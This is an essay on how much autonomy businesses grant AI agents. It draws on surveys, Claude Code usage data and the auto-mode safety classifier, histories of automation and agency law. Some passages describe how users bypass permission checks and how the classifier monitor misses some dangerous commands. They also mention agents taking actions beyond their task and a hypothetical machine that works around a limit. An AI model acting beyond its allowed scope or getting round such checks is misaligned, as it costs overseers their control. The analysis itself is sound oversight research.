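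In other surveys, the share of companies that let agents act alone ranges from a tenth to more than half. Tata Consultancy Services, another Indian IT firm, polled more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, as reported in Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. The business publisher PYMNTS studied large US companies. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) presents the accountancy firm's poll of 1,754 business and government leaders. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a poll of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reports the August results of a recurring poll of companies by the news site VentureBeat.

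| Source | Share | What that share of respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sostav | 10% | Agents make decisions without human sign-off in several business functions |
| PYMNTS | 20% | They would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently |
| EY | 41% | Agents make or approve material business decisions |
| Help Net Security | 54–59%, depending on the type of AI | AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes with no human approval |
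| Plumb | 56% of companies with autonomous agents | Some software changes go live on automated checks alone, or will within a year |

The lowest and highest figures could describe the same company. Suppose a retailer's agent pays refunds of up to $50 without anyone reviewing them. The retailer would count among companies whose AI acts without routine review in the survey that Help Net Security covers, and among those whose agents do simple, rules-based tasks in the Infosys survey. The Help Net Security figures also include robotic process automation, software that follows a script and usually runs without approval for each action.

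Executives also do not always know what their staff's software does. In the same survey, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it, and 31% reported unapproved tools in use. VentureBeat's 56% was down from 75% a month earlier, and a drop that large may be partly due to differences in who responded.

Infosys, Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services and EY all sell advice or services to companies adopting AI. They profit both from enthusiasm about agents and from worry about controlling them, so it is hard to guess which way their surveys might be biased. The Tata survey provides the most direct evidence on purchasing. Its respondents gave security, risk management and regulation more weight than cost or speed of deployment when choosing AI products, though executives have little reason to tell a surveyor anything else.

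### What happens as users gain experience

Records of use avoid some of these problems because they capture what people did. The largest set concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

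Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic thinks this is because new users approve each action and so rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in if it goes wrong.

That explanation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user already had enough help. A rise in interruptions can therefore reflect impatience as well as closer supervision.

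The rise in automatic approval has a similar weakness, because people who reach 750 sessions differ from people who try the product a few times. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out in mid-February, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 never require approvals and 80 always do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share working without approvals has risen from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed their habits.

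Anthropic points out that Claude Code also required approval for every action by default. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before declining somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline reflects a doubling in the number of users and people returning from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. Because the earlier growth was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

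To support this, Anthropic cites a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR measures a task's difficulty and not how long the model runs. A more basic problem is that METR's figure is for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. A careful buyer wouldn't leave an agent alone with work it fails that often, so much of the supposed overhang may be ordinary caution.

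Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% of actions on complex ones. Anthropic's main explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

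An AI model made all these judgments by looking at one action at a time, so it could have missed a person who checked the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering. Programmers can often undo a bad change, so their habits may be a poor guide to how much autonomy a retailer would give an agent over refunds.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence about who sets an agent's goals. The analysis used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This split is close to Reed and colleagues' distinction between goal autonomy and solution autonomy.

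Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, five when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. Experts gave the agent more autonomy, perhaps because they could specify the job better and tell when it went wrong. The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Agents with standing instructions are most likely to run in those sessions.

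### Automatic approval as the default

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool originally asked users for approval by default, so they could not leave it to work on a large task alone, and some programmers bypassed the checks altogether. As a compromise, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

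Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had already set a default kept it. Large companies on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps for individuals and teams.

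Anthropic justified the change with evidence that users had already stopped checking. Users approved 97% of permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

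Users scrutinized plans much more than individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3% of the requests. Like the figures on who makes decisions, this suggests that programmers choose the task themselves and leave the steps to the agent. Similarly, about half of the programmers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave agents high autonomy in testing and writing documentation, but only 34% did so in planning.

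Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the clerk in the earlier refund example had a catch rate of 13.6%, the approval would save $0.68 instead of $4.00, barely more than its $0.50 cost.

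The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm anything of their own. They might have checked a request to delete their own files more carefully. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. It also reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

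The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. In response, he looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage.

Auto mode can be read as supporting either side's prediction. An agent in auto mode acts without a person's approval, and the developer made this the normal setting, as Hendrycks would expect. But auto mode is also the kind of less burdensome control that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The experience of the payroll company Gusto fits their prediction. According to Anthropic, Gusto's engineers were tiring of permission requests and drifting towards bypassing them, so the company adopted auto mode, which has since blocked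 something in about 10% of sessions. Gusto thus replaced a control that had already failed with one that catches more.

The replacement depends on an AI system from the same company that makes the agent. A flaw in that system could affect every customer at once, whereas tired programmers make different mistakes from one another. Auto mode also spread without users having to choose it. In terms of the Price equation, part of the rise in autonomy comes from a developer revising its product rather than from buyers choosing between products. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode, so switching to it won't necessarily let a user avoid automatic review.

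### Preference or unreliability

The figures on short tasks and automatic approval don't show how much autonomy buyers will want better agents to have. If buyers restrict agents only because agents make mistakes, they will loosen the restrictions as mistakes become rarer, but if they value control for other reasons, they will keep some restrictions even on very reliable agents.

Much of the evidence suggests that buyers limit agents' autonomy because agents are unreliable. Reliability was the main worry of the builders Pan and colleagues studied, and 55% of the leaders in EY's survey named agents' reliability or judgment among their top three barriers. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People supervised less as results improved, although these figures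 don't establish that one caused the other.

Programmers also want more than reliability. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy, programmers asked in over half the responses for agents with clear limits, visible actions or changes that someone could undo. The study also found that differences between programmers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. If everyone set autonomy by how well agents perform each activity, the activity should explain more of the variation. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and each programmer's own pattern across activities, so this evidence is only suggestive.

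Some people also have limits they say they would never drop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. But 82.2% were more willing to grant a request if the agent was working in an isolated environment, and 81.3% if the access had clear bounds. Many of them would accept a lot of autonomy within such limits. Some who said "never" in the survey might also give way if an agent became very useful.

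Records of use aren't clear evidence of preferences either. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them. Yet most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them, so people can want to be asked and still approve requests without reading them.

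Being able to control agents may also make buyers more willing to grant them autonomy. In EY's survey, 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Of these, 54% trusted agents to make financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. The 6% is only about 105 organisations, and EY notes that the link is a correlation. Companies already keen on agents may have bought better controls. But if better controls do lead buyers to delegate more, a developer could win customers by making agents easier to limit and correct, as expected if buyers are cautious.

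In August, Anthropic moved users who had never picked a setting to auto mode, and switching back takes a keystroke. The share who went back to approving each action, and stayed there, would roughly measure how many want approval for its own sake. Comparing users who were moved with Enterprise customers whose administrators had not yet switched would help separate the effect of the default from other changes that month. The test would still miss people who want control but never look at the settings.

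A controlled experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could give a few hundred retailers the same complaints agent, with a verified error rate of one refund in 1,000 for half of them and one in 20,000 for the rest. Half of each group could also reverse any refund within a day. If retailers stop requiring approvals wherever errors are rare, they were responding to unreliability. If many still require approvals at one error in 20,000, they want control for some other reason. If being able to reverse refunds makes most of the difference, they mainly want to limit the damage.

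Researchers would also need to follow the same companies over several years and record which restrictions they drop first. A retailer that lets its agent issue refunds without approval but keeps its spending cap has given the agent more autonomy and still controls it. A retailer that also lifts the cap and gives the agent its bank password has given up much more control. Most current surveys would record both as granting more autonomy.

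The largest gap in the data concerns the goals buyers give agents. Steps, approvals and interruptions measure how autonomous an agent is but not whether its goal is open-ended. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that users make most of the decisions about what to do, but it covers only sessions with a person present. To learn whether buyers are moving towards open-ended goals, researchers would have to examine the standing instructions of agents that run unattended.

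## Whether past markets chose partial or full automation

AI agents haven't been on sale long enough to show how much freedom buyers will give a machine that rarely makes mistakes, but older kinds of automation have. Lifts, telephone exchanges, autopilots, trading programs and self-driving cars each took over work from people, and several became very reliable. Buyers in some of these industries removed the person altogether, while others have kept a human operator.

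Automation is partial if somebody operates the machine or watches over it while it works, and full if nobody does. A person may still choose a fully automated machine's goal, as an elevator passenger does by pressing the button for the ninth floor.

### Passenger lifts

Lifts that needed no trained operator date from the 1890s. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces their spread from private houses to small apartment buildings. The passenger opened and closed the doors by hand, and the lift answered only one call at a time. That was good enough for a house but not for an office block during the morning rush.

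In 1925 a team at Otis, the American lift maker, applied for patents on three versions of a system that stopped at the right floors automatically. The first had no operator. The second kept an operator to press the floor buttons, close the doors and start the car. The third was for department stores, where the operator also announced the goods on each floor. Gray sees the large number of switches on the operator's panel in the second version as a sign of reluctance to remove the operator from large, fast lifts.

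Owners could now choose, and their choice depended on the type of building. Gray, in a later part of the same series, cites an Otis estimate that running two lifts around the clock took four operators and cost about $4,000 a year. Apartment houses could save that money. Busy buildings typically kept operators, and some owners bought a lift that an operator ran at rush hour and passengers ran the rest of the time. In 1931, Popular Science called the Empire State Building's 58 automatic lifts "electrical robots". The building still employed 100 operators, according to *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, a November 1963 news item reposted by Real Time 1960s.

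Busy offices began to remove elevator operators in about 1950. Time's *Goods & Services*, reporting on a new Otis installation in Illinois, put the extra cost of a self-service system at only 2½%. Some people in the trade thought elevators without operators were impractical in busy offices. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent by one of them, Otis construction supervisor Joshua Shirley, who proposed to move the operator to a console on the ground floor and have him watch each car on television. Buildings switched to push buttons instead.

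The change then happened quickly. The union president quoted in the 1963 item said that the number of lift operators in New York had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on new automatic lifts, dismiss 65 operators and recover the cost within five years, which implies a saving of about $6,150 per operator per year.

Landlords decided whether to replace lift operators, and passengers had little say. Early riders of operatorless lifts often walked back out, according to Gizmodo. In 1953 a Chicago union leader, whose appeal Pessimists Archive reproduces, told tenants that removing operators wouldn't lower their rent and that operators prevented assaults and robberies. Some women in New York refused to board an empty lift. Landlords saved the operators' wages, while tenants bore any loss of security. A few newer buildings put cameras in the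 lifts and had the doorman watch the screens, restoring some supervision.

A strike by New York's lift operators in 1945 kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. It gave landlords a reason to want automatic lifts, but nobody could yet sell them one that coped with a busy office. Gizmodo treats the strike as the turning point, though the city still had 35,000 operators five years later.

### Telephone exchanges

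Telephone operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical replacement in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was sending his calls to her husband, a competitor. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, finished replacing its local operators in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the replacement took 89 years from Strowger's invention.

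AT&T's trials of automatic switchboards in the early 1900s found no material savings and no better service. Small independent companies adopted Strowger's system earlier, especially in rural exchanges that couldn't staff a switchboard all night. AT&T's problem was in the cities, where the work grew much faster than the number of customers, since an area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In 1917 the company advised its subsidiaries to mechanise local calls in the largest cities, and its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones arrived in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

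The main obstacle, according to Feigenbaum and Gross, was everything operators did besides connecting calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who were having trouble. Before AT&T could remove the operators, it had to change its telephones, directories, accounts and prices, and teach customers to dial. Callers had been asking for exchanges by name, which a numeric dial couldn't handle, so the company added letters to the dial. A retailer might face the same obstacle in automating refunds, because the refund clerk may also be the one who notices that a batch of tables is arriving cracked.

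Once a city had automatic telephone switching, it almost completely replaced operators. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* reports a swift and permanent fall of 50–80% in the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone operators, the group from which the companies mostly hired. Some operators kept working for a time in long-distance and information services. Customers again did not make the choice, and some resented having to dial.

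AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so the case is poor evidence about competition. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation didn't weaken AT&T's motive to automate, because the company could use capital spending to justify higher prices. Still, it wasn't losing customers to a rival with cheaper exchanges, and a company that was might have automated sooner.

### Autopilots

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot near Paris in 1914 by flying with his hands in the air. In 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing, and in 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. Airliners now routinely land themselves in fog, but they still carry at least two pilots.

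Automation did shrink cockpit crews. A long-distance airliner in the 1950s might have had a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as its pilots. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit until a presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two could fly the new jets safely.

Airlines have a reason to want fewer pilots, but US rules require two on a scheduled airliner. Manufacturers have looked into letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and in 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor cite aviation as an industry where regulators held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. It is therefore hard to tell from the number of pilots how much automation the market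 would choose.

The rule makes sense because an airliner can't stop in mid-air. In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at night, put the plane into a stall and never recovered, and all 228 people aboard died. The accident shows why the plane needed pilots and how badly a person can perform when the automation disconnects without warning. Athey and colleagues' model of the employee who stops paying attention applies here too, since pilots who rarely fly by hand get less practice at it.

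### Share trading

Trading programs were given much more autonomy than autopilots because people couldn't keep up with them. Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a market with electronic price quotations. In January 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted that estimates typically attributed half or more of trading to high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that required a person to approve each order would have lost the trade before that person had read the price. Trading firms chose this automation themselves, and exchanges had reason to help because they earn fees on volume.

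On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. The official inquiry traced much of it to a program that a fund company had set to sell 75,000 futures contracts at 9% of the recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other programs traded the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the fund company's program sell faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Some economists doubt that one seller mattered so much. If the inquiry was right, an agent with a bounded goal did wide damage in the roughly twenty minutes it took to finish, and another automatic system stopped the slide before a person could have.

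Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such brake. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. That server ran long-retired code instead, which kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. In 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC later found that the company's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse.

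Rules that might have prevented this already existed. Since 2010 the SEC had required brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and cap their financial exposure, and in 2013 it fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. Exchanges later began offering "kill switches" that cut off a firm's orders, and in 2014 the SEC set new standards for the systems of exchanges and other trading venues. From 2018 the EU required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

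The industry ended up with programs that act without approval inside hard limits, much like the refund agent with a $50 cap. Competition produced the programs, but the limits mostly followed a public disaster or a regulator's order. Knight had a strong reason to buy a cheap safeguard, since it bore nearly all of its loss itself and was taken over within a year, but it hadn't bought one. This counts against the idea that buyers who bear the losses from failures will reliably choose control, though Knight's competitors could at least learn from its loss.

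### Self-driving cars and driver assistance

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of a market that rewards safety. They compare four companies.

- **Waymo**, owned by Google's parent company, reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and published data voluntarily. It leads the industry in safety and in business.
- **Cruise**, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. It lost its licence and closed.
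- **Uber** had a notoriously lax safety culture in its self-driving unit and had to sell it.
- **Tesla** has often faced the accusation that it uses its customers as test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and left open how much its attitude would cost it.

One interpretation is that the correlation between safety and success is causal, and the details partly support this. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while the employee meant to supervise it was looking at her phone. In October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024.

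However, a regulator closed Cruise, not its customers, and GM then lost patience with the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", with the threat of losing a licence as a constant check, but it seems to have been decisive here. Waymo also started earlier, in 2009, and had a very rich parent. Four companies are too few to separate these causes.

Tesla's later record fits the argument least well. Its main automation product is driver assistance, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner is supposed to watch the road. At the end of 2025, the company reported about 1.1 million active users of the most advanced version, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Partial automation of this kind is now common. In China, according to the industry ministry, more than 60% of new passenger cars sold in the first seven months of 2025 could steer and control their own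 speed under a driver's supervision.

Driverless services are growing too, from a much smaller base. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) puts Waymo, the leading American company, at more than 400,000 trips a week and lists its cities as Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami. That is fewer than one in 10,000 of the roughly one billion trips Americans make each day by all means of transport. The Chinese company Baidu reported a peak of 250,000 driverless trips a week in October 2025. Tesla opened its own taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began running some cars without one.

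The fully automated cars run in fleets, while the partly automated ones belong to drivers. A fleet operator can keep its cars to streets it has mapped and tested, but a carmaker can't confine its customers to one city. *Regulating Robotaxis* adds that fleets are easier to regulate than millions of car owners, and that US authorities have therefore required more of them, including incident reports and, in some states, more insurance.

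Buyers have shown less interest in systems between partial and full automation. Mercedes-Benz sold a system that let the driver look away from the road in certain motorway traffic, and accepted liability while it was on. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the updated S-Class because demand was weak. Drivers may not have wanted to pay extra for a system that worked on so few roads.

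Strong sales of supervised driving systems don't show that buyers supervise them. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* describes the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove under a truck in Florida in 2016. His hands were off the wheel for 37 of the 37½ minutes that Autopilot was on, and he touched the wheel eight times in response to warnings. A survey that counted him as a supervised user based on the product he bought would have misreported how he used it.

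### Mindell's case for supervised autonomy

David Mindell, a historian of technology at MIT who has also worked on underwater robots, thinks that people normally stay involved when work is automated. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) he rejects as myths the beliefs that machines progress from human control to remote control to full autonomy, that a machine takes over a person's job and leaves everything else as it was, and that any useful robot works entirely on its own. His evidence comes from the deep sea, aircraft, war and space, where machines have long done dangerous work. He finds that engineers in these fields repeatedly set out to build fully autonomous systems, and that the people who used them brought human judgment back in.

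The Moon landings are Mindell's best-known case, from his earlier book *Digital Apollo* (2008). The lunar module's computer could in principle have flown the craft all the way down, but on all six landings the commander took over for the last stretch. He chose the landing spot and steered with a hand controller while the software fired the thrusters. Mindell also describes airlines that could have used automatic landing in fog but instead bought displays that help a pilot land by hand.

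Lifts are the clearest counterexample. Shirley's television console was designed for supervised autonomy, but building owners chose lifts with nobody in charge. Waymo is another counterexample. In 2015 Mindell was sceptical of Google's plan for a car with no steering wheel, and Waymo now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. He could fairly reply that Waymo employs staff who respond when a car requests help with a confusing situation, and that lifts have emergency telephones. But these people help when called rather than watching every journey, and a lift company can look after thousands of lifts with a small staff. If that counts as supervision, almost all automation would qualify.

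Mindell's examples also come from space agencies, navies and research institutes, whose work changes from one mission to the next and which can afford to pay for a person's judgment. Buyers of routine services such as lifts have little reason to pay for an operator.

### Closed tasks and contained failures

Perhaps buyers remove the human operator when the task is closed, meaning designers can list nearly every situation in advance, and when the machine can stop without doing much harm. *The Evolution of Elevators* describes the lift's job as moving people and goods safely and quickly from one altitude to another, which is a very closed task. The five histories mostly fit this pattern.

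| | What prevailed | Time taken | Closed task? | Can it stop safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | No operator | About 70 years, 1890s to 1960s | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone exchanges | No operator for ordinary calls | 89 years, 1889 to 1978 | Yes | Yes, at the cost of a lost call |
| Airliners | Two pilots with a lot of automation | Over a century, unfinished | Partly | No |
| Share trading | Programs that act alone within limits | About 40 years, 1971 to 2010 | No | Usually, if somebody has built the switch |
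| Cars | Driver assistance widely, driverless cars in some cities | Over two decades, unfinished | Only on mapped streets | Often, though not in Cruise's case |

Share trading is an exception to the rule. It is an open task, because prices depend on what everyone else's programs are doing, and the Flash Crash spread well beyond the program that the inquiry blamed. Firms still automated it fully because the fastest trader won. Speed can evidently outweigh a task's openness, as Gwern's argument about Amdahl's law would predict, at least until something goes badly wrong.

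Metro trains show that a closed task isn't sufficient for full automation either. *Regulating Robotaxis* counts the people mover in Morgantown, West Virginia, which has run without drivers for fifty years, among the precedents for driverless cars. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations on a closed track since 1968, but each still has an operator in the cab to work the doors and start the train. Removing the operator would have required expensive station changes and a fight with the unions.

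Another weakness of the hypothesis is that engineers often close a task in order to automate it. For example, lift shafts have doors, AT&T rearranged its numbering, and Waymo maps its streets. In 2015, when a Volvo prototype lost its way during a demonstration in Los Angeles, a company executive told the mayor, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" Whether a task is closed may therefore matter less than what it would cost to close it and who would pay.

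A furniture retailer needs only a few limits on refunds to make its refund agent much like an automatic lift. No company can do the same for an agent told to increase profit without replacing that instruction with a list of smaller tasks.

### How far the record can be trusted

Lists like this one rarely include products that buyers rejected, because historians write about machines that changed something. The economist James Bessen avoided that problem by starting from all 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* reports that by 2010 he could attribute the disappearance of only one, the lift operator, largely to automation. On this count, partial automation has been the usual outcome by a wide margin. But his measure is strict. Telephone operators don't count, even though AT&T completely automated connecting local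 calls, because other companies and services continued to employ some.

The five histories are also weaker evidence about buyers than they seem. A monopoly chose the telephone exchange, and landlords chose the lift. The law has kept a second pilot in the cockpit, and a state agency took Cruise off the road. Unions delayed some changes, and the New York strike may have hastened another. Only share trading and cars come close to showing buyers choosing between rival products. Traders chose full automation, while most car buyers chose a system they are supposed to supervise.

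None of these machines could choose its own intermediate steps. Knight's server did enormous damage by rapidly repeating one mistake, but any working cap would have stopped it because the program couldn't look for a way around the cap. The record is therefore good evidence about when buyers stop paying someone to watch a machine, but much weaker evidence about how they value controllability. These buyers never had to assess anything like OpenAI's long-running model, or choose between a machine that accepts a limit and one that works around it.

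## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent does harm

If the retailer's complaints agent pays the same refund twice, the retailer loses the money whatever the law is. But if the agent rejects valid claims, the customers lose the money, and the retailer bears the loss only if someone can make it pay. Liability law therefore largely determines the buyer's share of the loss, and the value of an approval depends on that share.

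### Principals and human agents

Courts have long had rules for people who act through other people. American courts often follow the summaries of common law written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definition of agency, which arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. Contracts the agent had authority to make then bind the principal.

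Authority covers more than explicit instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and picks a $150 courier over a $75 postal service. If a reasonable person in his position could have thought the employer would want that, he had implied authority, and the employer must reimburse him. Authority can also come from how an employer presents someone to others. If a retailer introduces somebody as its purchasing manager, his orders will generally bind the retailer, even if it has privately told him to spend no more than $500.

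Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects people who deal with agents because principals could otherwise keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody would dare deal with an agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded his authority.

American law also distinguishes agents by the scope of their work. The South Dakota Legislature's *Definition and Kinds of Agency*, which preserves a rule from 1877, calls an agent for one act or transaction a special agent and every other agent a general agent. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a landowner appoints a broker to find a buyer for his land for at least $150,000. She finds one at $160,000 and signs the contract, but her signature doesn't bind him because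 she had authority only to find a buyer. A shop manager, who orders stock and hires staff year after year, is a general agent.

People have appointed general agents for centuries, which suggests that buyers will want AI agents for more than single tasks. But the principal keeps control of a general agent and can give new instructions or dismiss the agent. The principal also takes on more risk, because outsiders can reasonably assume that a shop manager, for example, is allowed to place orders. The law allows continuing authority but gives principals a modest reason to keep it narrow.

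Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if it supervised the employee well. This usually doesn't extend to independent contractors, whom the *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) defines as people whose physical conduct the hiring party has no right to control. If courts treated a highly autonomous AI agent as a contractor, a retailer using one could reduce its liability by supervising it less.

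### Why software is not a legal agent

Courts are unlikely to treat AI systems as legal agents soon, because only a person can be a legal agent. "Person" includes companies and governments, which can hold rights and owe duties. Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement classes computer programs with animals and objects, as instruments of whoever uses them. It applies this to programs "at present", which leaves room for change. Powell, who would recognise autonomous systems as persons, thinks the drafters had simple programs in mind.

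Treating the agent as a tool stops the retailer from blaming it as a separate party. But it can leave an injured customer worse off than if a clerk had made the same mistake. If a clerk was careless, the customer only has to prove the clerk's carelessness, and the retailer pays. If the agent erred, the customer will usually have to prove that the retailer was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it. A retailer that took sensible precautions might owe nothing for a bizarre mistake. An article in Communications of the ACM argues for treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents partly for this kind of reason, since established law would then protect both users and the people their programs deal with.

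The same change would bring a new problem. Agency law disciplines human agents through money and reputation, and a disloyal agent can lose his pay, owe damages and face prosecution. Desai and Riedl point out that software doesn't weigh penalties as a person does. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring or enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. Any legal pressure has to fall on the people and companies behind the agent.

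Identifying the responsible company can be hard. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that the model's trainer, the hosting firm, the application developer and the user all shape what an agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent. The retailer chose the agent's permissions, but the behavior that caused the harm may come from training the retailer never saw.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

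American law on contracts between machines is older and more settled. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, and lets a program form one with a person (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). Federal law on electronic signatures has a similar rule that also covers New York. It applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

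If the retailer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 table legs instead of 1,000, the retailer can't get out of the contract by showing that no employee saw the order. Ordinary law on mistakes still applies, so a supplier that must have realised the order was an error may not be able to enforce it. If the quantity was plausible, the retailer will probably have to pay or negotiate.

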